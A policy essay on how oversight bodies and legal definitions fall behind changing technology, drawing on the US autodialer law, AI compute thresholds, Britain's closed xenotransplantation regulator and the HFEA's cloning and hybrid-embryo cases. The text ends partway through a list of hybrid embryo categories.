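# Keeping AI Oversight Bodies Useful When the Technology They Were Built For Changes

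## What does it mean for an oversight body to be built around one way of making a technology?

When a legislature regulates a new technology, it usually starts by describing what the technology is or how people make it. It also gives an oversight body (a public authority, office or committee that monitors, advises on or regulates the technology) a remit, meaning the matters that the law assigns to it. The description tends to assume the current technical paradigm, which is the dominant way of building the technology. Engineers may later change the paradigm while the legal text stays the same. Several recent AI laws are open to this problem because they identify AI models by the way developers now train them. An American law on telephone marketing shows how the problem can unfold over thirty years.

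### The autodialer

In 1991 Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act after widespread anger about automated sales calls. The act bans calls to mobile phones, emergency lines and hospital rooms from an "automatic telephone dialing system". It defines such a system as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and dial them. This wording fitted the particular nuisance of machines that make up numbers, or run through them in order, and so sooner or later ring an emergency line or tie up every line of a business at once.

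Telemarketers moved on to calling lists of chosen people. In 2002 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the act, noted in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991* that new technologies let telemarketers target potential customers better. A year later it decided that some "predictive dialers", machines that work through a list and time the calls to suit the sales staff, counted as autodialers even if they contained no number generator. According to an industry petition against that approach, the *CI TCPA Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2012), the FCC reasoned that calling from lists had become cheaper than calling at random, and it did not want telemarketers to escape the act by switching equipment.

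Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, sued Facebook because it kept texting him about a login to one. Facebook's system sent messages to numbers in a database and did not generate any numbers itself. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously declined to stretch the autodialer ban in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) to cover such a system. As a result, the ban does not reach the targeted dialling that now dominates the industry, as Shanor (2021) explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*. The justices acknowledged at the end of the opinion, reprinted by Constitutional Law Reporter (2021), that the number generator described in the statute, and perhaps the act itself, may be "senescent". But they wrote that "this Court cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology", as quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson.

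So the regulator noticed the change within about eleven years, but it lacked the power to change the definition. Other rules stayed useful for longer. The act separately bans calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the ruling did not affect this because the ban depends on what the person who picks up hears, not on how the machine found the number. The FCC's 2003 rules, which the Federal Register (2003) summarises, also limited the nuisance itself by requiring telemarketers to abandon no more than three percent of the calls that a person answers.

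### How developers make an AI model

The terms used in AI oversight come from the current way of building large models. The first and broadest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make "Paris" more likely. The software repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts, for example, ten thousand mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour led to correct ones.

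Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For pretraining, engineers use a rule of thumb of about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before any reinforcement learning.

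Two further techniques can raise a model's abilities without adding much to that total. The first is using more inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses when someone runs it. A developer can let the same model write 50,000 words of working instead of 500 before it answers a hard question. The answer then takes roughly a hundred times as much computation and is often better. The second is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one. If a large model writes out a million solved problems and a developer trains a small model on them, the small model picks up part of the large one's skill with a fraction of the training compute.

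### Three forms of dependence

A rule can depend on this paradigm through a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's frontier AI law sets one of 10²⁶. Any such threshold rests on the assumption that more training compute produces a more capable model, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Distillation and long reasoning at inference both weaken the link between training compute and capability.

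An oversight body can also be built around a named class of technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is explicitly about a "new technological paradigm" built on foundation models. It describes these as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and compute to produce and can power many different applications. A model with the same abilities that took little data and compute to produce would fit only part of this description.

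Class names also carry assumptions from earlier technology. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most legal and standards definitions descend from a few sources, notably the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. As a result, different jurisdictions share the same language and its ambiguities. Terms that suited earlier machine learning fit today's language models less well. Even the word "model" once meant a representation of something outside itself, and it is hard to say what a chatbot's model represents.

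The EU's AI Act gives different duties to the providers of a model and the providers of the system around it, which causes practical problems where the two meet. In 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over its use of personal data. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the underlying model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not affect it.

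Finally, an oversight body can depend on a particular method or moment. The autodialer definition named a method. In AI, a duty to notify an authority before a training run relies on there being a distinct run with a beginning. A duty to publish test results on release relies on the model being finished by then, and on the danger starting only when the public gets access. These assumptions are unreliable if a developer keeps training a model that is already on sale, or uses a powerful one in-house for months before release.

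A single law can combine these forms. California's law sets a threshold in operations, but only for foundation models, so both the threshold and the class of model would have to be right.

### Why use a proxy at all?

Despite these weaknesses, legislators regulate arithmetic because it is easier to measure than what worries them, which is what a model could do in the wrong hands or beyond anyone's control. No one can observe that before the model exists, and testing it afterwards is difficult. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Lawmakers therefore use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is about. Speed limits work the same way, since a police officer can measure a car's speed much more easily than the danger it poses.

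Training compute has several advantages as a proxy. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the size of the model and the data, and an inspector can check the developer's claim against records of chips and running time. A small company can establish with one multiplication, and without hiring a lawyer, that the law does not apply to it. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that policymakers arrange in advance for ways to adapt them, including ways to replace the metric itself. Replacing the metric is easy to overlook, but raising a threshold does not help if compute is no longer the right thing to measure.

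### What can change, and what happens to the overseer

A technology can stall and later return, as animal-to-human transplants did, or another technique can replace the one in the statute, as calling from lists replaced calling at random. A technology can also spread into ordinary products until few people notice it as separate. Spam filters and translation tools are AI, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that they entered daily life over decades without much public attention. The inputs a rule measures can also stop predicting the technology's effects, even though the basic technique stays the same. For example, developers might keep training the same sort of neural network but get far more from each unit of training compute. This is probably the hardest change for an oversight body to spot, because the rule still applies to some developers and the body still receives their paperwork.

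The most familiar result for the overseer is under-inclusion, where the rule misses cases it was meant to catch, such as the texts to Duguid. A rule can also be over-inclusive. If computing becomes cheap enough, a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover models that nobody considers dangerous. One rule can make both errors at once, missing a powerful distilled model while covering a large, unremarkable one. Over-inclusion is easier to notice, because companies that face pointless duties complain, while companies outside the rule have little reason to mention it. The autodialer gap came to light in court partly because the act lets private individuals sue, for up to $1,500 a call.

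Duties can also fall due at the wrong time, for instance when a safety report is due at public release but the model's first risky use came long before. A body may also end up with nothing to do, either because the technology stalls or because a new technique replaces it and the body's remit names only the old one. An idle body may still be worth keeping, since the technology may come back, but it is an easy target for budget cuts.

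### Collingridge's dilemma and regulatory disconnection

Legislators who wait for a technology to settle down may find that it has become very hard to control, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people need to know what those effects are and be able to change the technology, but they can rarely do both at once. In the central passage, quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Collingridge says that no one can predict the social consequences early on. By the time the harmful ones come to light, the economy and everyday life often depend so heavily on the technology that it is very hard to rein in. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes this later difficulty in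 terms of the constituencies that by then have a stake in the technology continuing.

Lawmakers face a version of the same dilemma when they write legal definitions. A legislature that acts early must guess which features of the technology will last. If it guesses wrong, companies may have built their compliance departments, and perhaps their product plans, around the definition by the time the error is clear, and some of them will oppose changing it.

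The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls the wider problem "regulatory connection". In *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors* (2019), Brownsword divides it into knowing when and how to engage with an emerging technology, and keeping the law connected to the technology as it develops and to the purposes people use it for. Precise wording makes the second task harder. People who face penalties can reasonably expect the law to be clear, so legislators try to describe the technology exactly as it stands. Brownsword argues that the more exact the description, the sooner it is likely to become outdated.

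Regulatory disconnection occurs when a technology changes and the rules written for it no longer fit. *Four key regulatory challenges* (Brownsword and Goodwin, 2012) holds regulators answerable for failing to reconnect as well as for failing to connect initially. *Regulating Disruption and Development of the Disruption Calculus* (Walker-Munro, 2019) distinguishes regulators that lose their connection to the legal framework behind them from those that lose their connection to their original objectives. The FCC had the first problem, since it knew what it wanted to stop but had no valid legal text that let it do so. An AI office that kept collecting compute figures after they had stopped indicating risk would have the second problem, and might take longer to notice it.

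Disconnection is sometimes deliberate. *Technology's Ability to Escape the Legal System* describes cases of deliberate evasion and of more artful avoidance. A published compute threshold encourages some of this because a developer can choose to stop just short of it.

Brownsword and Goodwin point out in *Regulatory connection I* that a disconnected rule rarely leaves a complete legal void, because general law such as product liability still applies. But much of that protection works only after someone has been hurt, so it is a poor substitute when the feared harm is very large.

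### Why neutral wording is not enough

One answer is to leave the technique out of the law and regulate effects or functions instead. The surviving ban on prerecorded voices suggests that this can work, but wording broad enough to survive a change of technique can also cover nearly everyone. Duguid, for example, read the act as covering any equipment that could store numbers and dial them, which is close to a technology-neutral definition. The Court objected that this "would capture virtually all modern cell phones", so ordinary people might be liable for using speed dial.

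In *Regulatory connection II*, Brownsword and Goodwin list technology-neutral drafting among several ways to make a law less rigid, and say that none is guaranteed to work. A flexible rule can adapt as the technology changes, but the people subject to it also need to know what it requires of them. A statute covering "any AI model capable of causing severe harm" would still apply if training methods changed. Yet developers would need to know whether a given model counted, and someone would have to write a test to settle it. That test would again rely on a proxy, now in the oversight body's guidance rather than in the statute.

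Words that name no technique, such as "provider" and "release", can also rest on the assumption that one company finishes a product and hands it over. Sun and colleagues deal with this problem by giving conceptual definitions of models and systems that are meant to be general, and separate operational definitions explicitly for present-day neural networks. Under the operational definitions, a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture. These definitions will become outdated, but they were designed to be replaced without changing the conceptual ones. This works only if the oversight body has the power to replace them, which the FCC turned out not to have in 2003.

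## What happened to Britain's xenotransplantation regulator when the transplants did not come, and then did?

Unlike the Federal Communications Commission, which outlasted its definition of an autodialer, Britain's specialist regulator for xenotransplantation has gone. The government's definition of the technology, which covers transplanting live animal organs, tissues or cells into people, still works. The government set up the regulator in 1997, when pig hearts for patients seemed close, and closed it in 2006, before anyone in Britain had carried out such a transplant. Just over fifteen years later, surgeons in the United States transplanted a pig's heart into a living man.

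### Two reports and an interim authority

In September 1995 Imutran, a Cambridge biotechnology company, announced that it expected to transplant pig hearts into patients in 1996. It had bred pigs with a human gene that reduces rejection. According to *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*, two of ten monkeys with hearts from such pigs lived for more than 60 days, and one journalist called this the most exciting breakthrough since the first human heart transplant.

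The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *Animal-to-Human Transplants* (1996), accepted breeding pigs for organs but concluded that trials in people would be unethical for the time being. The council, an independent body that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology, was worried about infection. An experimental drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, but someone with a pig's heart might catch a pig virus and pass it on to people who never agreed to take part. The council wanted an advisory committee to approve each trial and hospital, make sure the source pigs were free of dangerous organisms, and keep a register of recipients. It said no trial should start until the committee was in place.

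The government had meanwhile appointed its own committee under Ian Kennedy, a professor of medical law who also sat on the Nuffield Council. The Kennedy report, *Animal Tissue into Humans* (1996), reached much the same conclusion. The Independent quoted the report's finding that it was "not currently acceptable to move to trials involving humans", and linked the finding to recent research on viruses in pig DNA.

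In January 1997 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, accepted Kennedy's recommendations and announced the UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority (UKXIRA). *UK to ban pig transplants to humans says Dorrell*, in The Pharma Letter, reported that the new body would regulate the field "until there is a suitable opportunity for primary legislation". Parliament never passed that legislation, so UKXIRA remained an interim, non-statutory body throughout its existence.

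### Four applications

UKXIRA advised ministers on whether particular proposals to transplant animal material into people were acceptable. A health minister told Parliament that it was also a "focal point" for the subject (Hansard, 2003). Department of Health guidelines, summarised by BioWorld, added a duty to consider the welfare of the source animals and left UKXIRA to prepare national procedures for monitoring patients. Participants in a discussion recorded by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000) heard that UKXIRA was trying to strike a balance between impossible standards, which would drive research to less demanding countries, and lax ones, which might allow another epidemic like HIV or BSE, the cattle disease that had spread to people.

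The draft monitoring rules suggest that UKXIRA's advisers took the risk of an epidemic very seriously. Recipients would have had to sign a contract promising never to have children or give blood, to use barrier contraception for life, and to let medical authorities monitor their sexual partners. *UK's first xenotransplantation license imminent*, an article from Progress Educational Trust, described this draft. Despite that title, UKXIRA approved none of the four applications it received from 1998 to 2003, mostly because the applicants had not supplied enough information, as Wright notes in *Book Review* (2006), a review of *Xenotransplantation: Law and Ethics* by Sheila McLean and Laura Williamson.

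The Department of Health also commissioned three reviews for UKXIRA between 1999 and 2001. Two dealt with infection and physiology. The third, on law and ethics, was by McLean, a Glasgow professor who was a member of UKXIRA from 1997 to 2002, according to Hansard.

### Why the field stalled

Pig cells carry a sugar called alpha-gal, which people lack and have antibodies against. When human blood enters an ordinary pig organ, the antibodies bind to the sugar and set off an attack that can destroy the organ within hours. Doctors call this hyperacute rejection. Imutran's extra gene weakened the attack but left the sugar in place. A team under David Ayares bred the first pigs without the sugar in 2003 (Thom, Ayres and Cooper, 2023, *Update on the ethical, legal, and technical challenges of translating xenotransplantation*). Even without the sugar, slower forms of rejection and problems with blood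 clotting remained.

The viruses were harder to assess. Pigs carry porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs) in their own DNA, so keeping the animals clean does not remove them. In 1997 researchers reported that these viruses could infect human cells in a laboratory dish. Nik Brown and Siân Beynon-Jones counted scientific articles on xenotransplantation in a European policy survey they edited, which includes Hansson and Lundin's *Nordic countries* (2010). The number using the word "xenotransplant" climbed steeply from 1994, peaked in 2000 and dropped sharply in 2001, while articles on PERVs increased. In its third annual report, UKXIRA warned that animal organs were unlikely to solve the organ shortage soon. Progress Educational Trust quoted UKXIRA member Herb Sewell as saying that scientists had found at least five more pig viruses and were "not sure how important these are". UKXIRA still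 opposed a moratorium on trials because it thought a viable treatment might arrive within a worthwhile time.

In the 1990s, the companies working on xenotransplantation in Britain included Imutran, which belonged to the Swiss drug company Novartis, and PPL Therapeutics in Edinburgh. Ravanan (2026) writes that the research had left the country by the early 2000s, and in July 2003 the minister told Parliament that no relevant organ transplant research was licensed under the law on animal experiments. Stem cells had also begun to look like a possible alternative, although the Council of Europe noted that they might replace only transplants of cells and tissue, not of complete organs.

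Regulation may have helped to push companies out of Britain, but the biology was not ready anywhere. Some researchers blamed the rules. In Lab News' *Lord Winston speaks out against 'blinkered' regulations* (2007), the fertility specialist Robert Winston complained that British rules were holding up work on genetically modified pigs. He said this ten months after UKXIRA had closed, so closing it had evidently not solved the problem. Strict rules are also a poor explanation for a worldwide stall. Wright cites a 2003 Council of Europe survey in which a fifth of the countries required no specific authorisation for xenotransplantation, and pig organs did not become a treatment in those countries either.

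### The closure and its critics

The minutes of UKXIRA's May 2006 meeting recorded that "there is currently very little going on" in xenotransplantation. The government disbanded UKXIRA that December. This did not require a statute, because UKXIRA had been set up without one.

Revised guidance replaced the regulator. In *The regulation of xenotransplantation in the United Kingdom after UKXIRA*, Williamson, Fox and McLean (2007) objected that this guidance left regulation largely to research ethics committees, the panels that review proposed studies on people. They argued that xenotransplantation needed specialist expertise and national oversight because it posed new kinds of risk, challenged the usual understanding of consent, and raised serious concerns about animal welfare.

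An ethics committee mainly asks whether a study treats its participants properly. With a pig organ, part of the danger falls on relatives, nurses and strangers, and judging that danger takes knowledge of animal viruses that few such committees have. Consent is also unusual, because a participant can normally leave a trial at any time, but a recipient who stops attending blood tests may put other people at risk. And if two committees in different cities set different monitoring rules, a virus could spread under the weaker rules.

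In their 2005 book, McLean and Williamson complained that UKXIRA could approve applications but had no remit to assess their ethics. They predicted that its role would be "significantly hampered unless statutory backing is provided". They wanted a stronger body, but the government chose a weaker arrangement instead.

There is a reasonable case for what the government did. By May 2006 UKXIRA had met thirty-two times, or eight times for every application it is known to have received. A committee with nothing to decide costs money, takes up the time of experts who could be useful elsewhere, and gets out of practice. If UKXIRA had carried on until 2022, the department would have had to keep recruiting virologists and surgeons to discuss operations that nobody was proposing, and much of what its members knew about pigs in 2006 would have gone out of date.

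No xenotransplant has yet taken place in Britain, so the critics' fear about ethics committees has not been tested in practice, and it is hard to argue that the closure harmed any patient. The stronger complaint is that Britain had no national body responsible for xenotransplantation when the technology came back.

### The transplants arrive

Gene editing revived the field, above all CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at chosen points. Breeders could now make many changes to one animal. Thom and colleagues describe a line of pigs with ten edits. Four of the edits switch off pig genes, including one that would let the organ grow too large for a person, and six add human genes that restrain the immune attack or prevent clotting.

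In January 2022 surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a heart from a genetically engineered pig into David Bennett, a man in his fifties who had only weeks to live. The heart worked immediately, and Bennett survived for 60 days. In March 2024 a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital received a pig kidney and went home two weeks later, as National Law Review reports.

By September 2026, five patients at that hospital had received kidneys from pigs bred by the company eGenesis. *Pig-to-human kidney transplants expand hope for the future* (Yoganathan, 2026) reports that in three of them the kidney worked for more than eight months without rejection or dialysis. The company had removed the three pig molecules most likely to provoke rejection, added seven human genes, and inactivated the viruses in the pigs' DNA that had caused alarm in 1997.

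One of the five, Tim Andrews, stayed off dialysis for 271 days, as Kuta (2026) reports in *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive*. Euronews' *Man lived with pig kidney as 'bridge' before human transplant* (2026) calls this a record, and the first successful use of an animal organ to support a patient until a human one became available. The pig kidney eventually began to fail, although doctors saw no sign of immune rejection. Andrews then received a kidney from a dead donor, and tests suggested that the pig organ had not made the human transplant any harder. These are good results for a handful of patients, but they cannot show whether a pig kidney is better than waiting on dialysis.

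The early American operations took place under "expanded access", which lets very ill patients try unapproved treatments when they have no satisfactory alternative. Fovargue (2025), in *Governance, regulation and public trust in xenotransplantation*, points out that this route lacks the safeguards of a clinical trial and carries no duty to publish results. Hospitals did not routinely share how they were watching for infections. Fovargue suggests that researchers may have been using expanded access to collect data in preparation for trials.

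Formal trials followed. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one that starts with six kidney patients and may grow to 50. Another uses pig livers outside the body to filter patients' blood, and it starts with four patients and may grow to 20. Both trials pause for a safety review before they expand. The FDA has since approved a small heart trial and a 33-patient trial of eGenesis kidneys, which is due to begin early in 2027. eGenesis hopes to win approval to sell its kidneys by the end of 2029.

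### What Britain had to rebuild

King's College London held a symposium on xenotransplantation in late 2022, the first such symposium in Britain for 20 years. The health department later set up an expert sub-group under the Implementation Steering Group for Organ Utilisation (ISOU). The sub-group's report, ISOU (2025), came out on 16 December 2025, almost four years after Bennett's operation. Ravanan writes that ministers have accepted its recommendations.

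The sub-group found a gap in the law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines made from cells and tissues, including animal ones, and the Human Tissue Authority regulates the use of human organs. Neither agency's legislation covers whole animal organs, which UKXIRA was set up to deal with. ISOU recommended treating all xenotransplants as advanced therapy medicinal products, a legal class for treatments based on genes, cells or tissues, with the MHRA as lead regulator. The 2006 guidance had already put them in that class, so part of the work was restoring an earlier decision.

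Under the proposals, the MHRA would remain the main regulator, and would need extra money and expertise to do the job. The 1986 act on animal experiments would protect any source pigs kept in Britain. A new advisory committee would coordinate the work and advise ministers. ISOU says the committee should be the "national focal point" for xenotransplantation, nearly the same phrase the minister used about UKXIRA in 2003.

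Other gaps will take longer to fill. Laboratories have not validated tests for some pig infections in human recipients, and Britain needs to be able to run these tests on patients and their contacts. ISOU also invited the Nuffield Council to update its 1996 ethical review. Until there is a clear regulator, Britain is poorly placed to handle an urgent request. The sub-group expects that families may ask for a pig organ when a relative is dying, perhaps a child who needs a heart. It warns that transplants outside a trial would be riskier and that doctors would learn less from them.

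Public opinion gives some support for having a visible regulator. In a survey of 3,193 people for the sub-group, 65% thought xenotransplantation should definitely or probably be allowed. The most common answer to what would encourage people to consider an animal organ was approval by an independent organisation similar to the MHRA.

The definition of xenotransplantation in the 2006 guidance did not need changing, and ISOU recommended keeping it. It covers any procedure that puts live animal tissues or organs into a person, or that returns human blood or cells to a person after contact with live animal material outside the body. It does not mention pigs, viruses or methods of genetic modification, so it fits both gene-edited kidneys and the American trial in which blood passes through an external pig liver.

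The names of organisations in the guidance aged much worse. ISOU says an update will have to remove references to the Gene Therapy Advisory Committee and the Health Protection Agency, neither of which still exists.

### The American route

In the United States, the FDA regulates animal organs for transplant as biologics, a class of medical products made from living material. Its authority comes from a general public health statute and does not depend on whether anyone is developing such organs. The health department also had a dedicated panel, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Xenotransplantation, but let it lapse in the mid-2000s. Both countries therefore lost their specialist forums when little was happening in the field, but only the United States still had an agency with clear legal authority when the Maryland surgeons wanted to operate.

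Jurisdiction left some questions unsettled. Thom and colleagues report a complaint that American guidelines call for "sufficient" or "adequate" safety evidence without specifying how much that is. Fovargue wants the FDA to explain more openly why it authorised the expanded-access transplants. A standing expert committee might have publicly pressed for a clearer standard and a more open explanation, though we cannot know whether Britain's would have.

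### What a dormant body could have kept

The government could have made UKXIRA dormant instead of closing it or paying it to meet for another fifteen years. A dormant body has no staff and holds no meetings, but it keeps its legal existence, its records and a condition under which someone must recall it. This would have required the statute that Dorrell promised, since ministers can easily forget a body that exists only by their own decision.

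A register of recipients would have been cheap, partly because it would have had few entries. Britain had no transplants of its own to record, but Wright mentions a Mexican clinic that was offering pig insulin cells to people with diabetes in 2006, and ISOU notes that recipients may travel between countries. A register could have helped a doctor treating a patient who had come home from such a clinic. The register's design (what to record, how long to store blood samples and who may see the data) was probably more valuable to keep than its entries. The Institute of Medicine's *Xenotransplantation* (1996) called for a central database the same year the Nuffield Council asked for its register, and Fovargue was still calling for a global one in 2025.

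Naming a successor would have been easy, but the 2006 guidance names organisations that no longer exist, which shows that such references can become outdated. It would be safer for a statute to give the duty to whichever body licenses medicines, so that the duty survives a reorganisation. The statute would also have to say that the duty covers whole organs, because guidance that points to the MHRA does not help much if the agency's legislation leaves them out.

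The recall condition is the hardest part to get right. If the government had agreed to recall UKXIRA once the number of research papers returned to its peak of 2000, the committee would have come back more than ten years before there was anything to regulate. Brown and Beynon-Jones found that the number had roughly returned to that peak by the end of the decade. A condition based on a technical breakthrough could have been just as misleading. In 2003, when UKXIRA still existed, the first pigs without alpha-gal might have looked like the decisive step, but it took another 19 years of work to get a pig heart into a living patient.

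A condition based on patient outcomes would have worked better. If recall had required a pig organ to keep a living person alive for 30 days anywhere in the world, Bennett's transplant would have met the condition in February 2022, giving British officials about three years before the FDA approved the first formal trials. A foreign regulator's approval of a trial would have been simpler to check, but it would have delayed recall until 2025, when ISOU's sub-group was already at work. Either rule would have needed an official to review the evidence once a year and report whether the condition had been met.

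Thirty days is easy to choose with hindsight, and in 2006 the government might well have picked a worse number. It could have reduced that risk by adding a fixed review every five years or so, whatever the state of the science. The same choice will come up again, because ISOU recommends that the new advisory committee be time-limited but proposes no condition for bringing it back.

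## What did hybrid embryos teach Britain's fertility regulator?

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses Britain's fertility clinics and research on human embryos. In November 2006, a month before the government disbanded UKXIRA, two groups of British scientists asked the HFEA for permission to put human DNA into animal eggs. Its founding statute did not mention embryos made this way. Parliament rewrote the statute to cover them, but by October 2009, when the new law took effect, all the British projects had ended. The HFEA carried on because hybrids had always been a tiny part of its work.

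### A definition about timing

The HFEA began with a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which the government set up in 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born. Its members could not agree on when a person's life begins. As Jackson explains in *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (2024), they asked instead what limits on embryo research would win public trust. Their report led to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which created the HFEA, made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and banned keeping such an embryo for more than 14 days.

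The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", including an egg in the process of fertilisation. In the House of Lords debate that settled this wording, peers were worried that the original bill left some doubt about whether its controls applied during the roughly 30 hours between the mixing of egg and sperm and the appearance of a two-cell embryo (Hansard, 1990). The government's amendment removed that doubt. Nobody in that exchange raised the possibility of an embryo made without sperm.

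Yet that same afternoon the peers allowed for a change of technique elsewhere in the bill. The draft referred to storing embryos by freezing, and the Duke of Norfolk had asked for wording that would also cover other methods. The government agreed, although no other method was then in use. Similar wording about how scientists create embryos might have prevented the litigation that followed.

The gap came from cell nuclear replacement, the cloning method that produced Dolly the sheep. A scientist replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, then prompts the egg to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. The Progress Educational Trust (PET), a charity concerned with fertility and genetics, noted that on the face of it the 1990 definition did not cover the result. The Act's ban on cloning was also tied to a particular technique. As PET's *Never mind the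 law on cloning* points out, the ban stopped the HFEA from licensing the replacement of a nucleus in an embryo's cell, but the method scientists later developed uses eggs. A cloned embryo therefore seemed to fall outside both the definition and the ban.

### The Quintavalle case

The government thought, on legal advice, that the HFEA could license cloning for research. Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the ProLife Alliance, a group that opposed such research, challenged this in court. In *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, decided on 15 November 2001, a High Court judge agreed with him that an embryo, as the Act defined it, required fertilisation. His victory meant that scientists could clone human embryos without a licence, and that the Act did not stop anyone from trying to clone a baby. Hansard (2001) records ministers explaining the defeat to the Lords eleven days later,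 and Parliament rushed through a separate act against reproductive cloning. The Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in January 2002, and the case went to the country's highest court, which was then a committee of the House of Lords.

Five judges gave the final ruling in March 2003, in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*. Lord Bingham began by saying that a court's job is to give effect to what Parliament was trying to achieve, so judges should read disputed words in the context of the whole statute, and the statute in the context of the situation that led to it. He warned that a purely literal approach would force drafters to provide for every contingency.

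He found that Parliament's purpose was to protect live human embryos outside the body. Given that purpose, the phrase "where fertilisation is complete" set the moment when protection begins. It described the embryos Parliament had in mind in 1990 and was not meant to exclude others. The 1990 debate supports this reading, since the peers were arguing about the 30 hours, not about methods of creating embryos.

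Lord Bingham still had to explain how an old text could apply to a newer technique. He said that words keep the meaning they had when Parliament used them, but can cover things that nobody had thought of. He gave the example of a judge in the 1970s who held that a tape recording was a "document" under court rules, because one of the main functions of a document is to provide information and a tape does that.

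The court judged whether such an extension was legitimate using a test that Howells traces in *Quintavalle, cloning and the Purposive Approach* (2010) to Lord Wilberforce's dissent in a 1981 case about nurses and a new abortion procedure. Under this test, a court may extend a statute to a new development if the statute has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. The cloned embryo passed because it was alive, human and outside the body, and leaving it out would have defeated the aim of comprehensive control. Lord Steyn, whom Jackson quotes, wrote that the protective purpose was "plainly not intended to be tied to the particular way" of creating an embryo.

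Quintavalle also argued that even if the Act covered cloned embryos, its ban on cloning prevented the HFEA from licensing them. The judges rejected this too. They read the ban literally, although they had read the Act's definition of an embryo more broadly than its wording suggested.

### The limits of relying on judges

The ruling kept a new technique under an experienced regulator without Parliament having to amend the Act at once. But it rested on Lord Bingham's claim that Parliament did not know in 1990 that an embryo could be created without fertilisation. PET's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* calls this "complete rubbish", because the Warnock report had discussed the possibility in 1984. The objection weakens that step of the argument more than the result, because members of Parliament may have read about cloning and still not have intended to leave it unregulated.

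A more practical weakness is that the legal position changed twice in sixteen months, and for two of those months scientists needed no licence to clone a human embryo. The courts considered the question only because a campaigner sued, and a gap that suits everyone who knows about it may never lead to a lawsuit. The judges could also decide only whether the Act covered cloned embryos, and could not write new rules for them. *Cell phoney*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, adds that the case drew judges into resolving fundamental ethical dilemmas.

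The method also depends on the statute having one clear purpose and on the extension doing little damage elsewhere. Bringing cloned embryos under the 1990 Act affected only a few laboratories. The US Supreme Court refused to extend the autodialer law in a way that would have covered nearly every mobile phone.

Judges gave the HFEA more discretion in 2005, when they let it permit the testing of embryos to find a tissue match for a sick child. According to PET's *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means*, they reasoned that a regulator exists to make informed and fairly quick decisions as techniques develop. Giving a regulator this discretion is a more dependable way to adapt than asking a court to reinterpret the definition each time, but it works only for matters already within the regulator's remit.

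### Human DNA in animal eggs

The scientists who applied in 2006 wanted embryonic stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. If they cloned an embryo from the skin cell of someone with Parkinson's disease, its stem cells would carry that person's genes, and researchers could watch the disease develop in a dish. Cloning uses many eggs, and good human eggs for research were scarce, so the scientists planned to use animal eggs instead. They would replace the egg's nucleus with a human one, producing an embryo whose DNA was about 99.9% human. The rest would be animal DNA in the egg's mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy.

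The applications came from King's College London and Newcastle University. In December 2006 the public health minister, Caroline Flint, published proposals that would have banned such embryos. The HFEA agreed a month later to regulate the work, but consulted the public before deciding anything. Pincock's *UK approves hybrid embryos* reported that 61% of the public accepted creating human-animal embryos if it might help to understand diseases, and 25% opposed it. The HFEA approved the technique in principle in September 2007. It licensed the two groups in January 2008 and a third, at Warwick University, that summer.

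Two campaign groups asked the High Court to review the licences, without success. PET reported that the court found the HFEA had followed the proper steps, and declined to judge the scientific advice the HFEA had taken. Parliament had by then approved this kind of research, and the court saw no sense in contradicting Parliament.

The closure of UKXIRA, the other national body concerned with combining human and animal material, probably had little to do with the HFEA's decision to take on hybrids. The scientists applied while UKXIRA still existed, and they chose the HFEA because they planned to make embryos. UKXIRA advised on transplants into people, and nobody was proposing to put a hybrid embryo into anyone. Its expertise would have mattered later, if a doctor had wanted to treat a patient with stem cells that still carried cow mitochondria. The closure did leave the HFEA as the only specialist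 body in the public argument about mixing species, but there is little evidence beyond the timing that it affected the decision.

### "Human admixed embryos"

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 amended the older Act and gave hybrids a legal category of their own, the "human admixed embryo". The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008) list five kinds:

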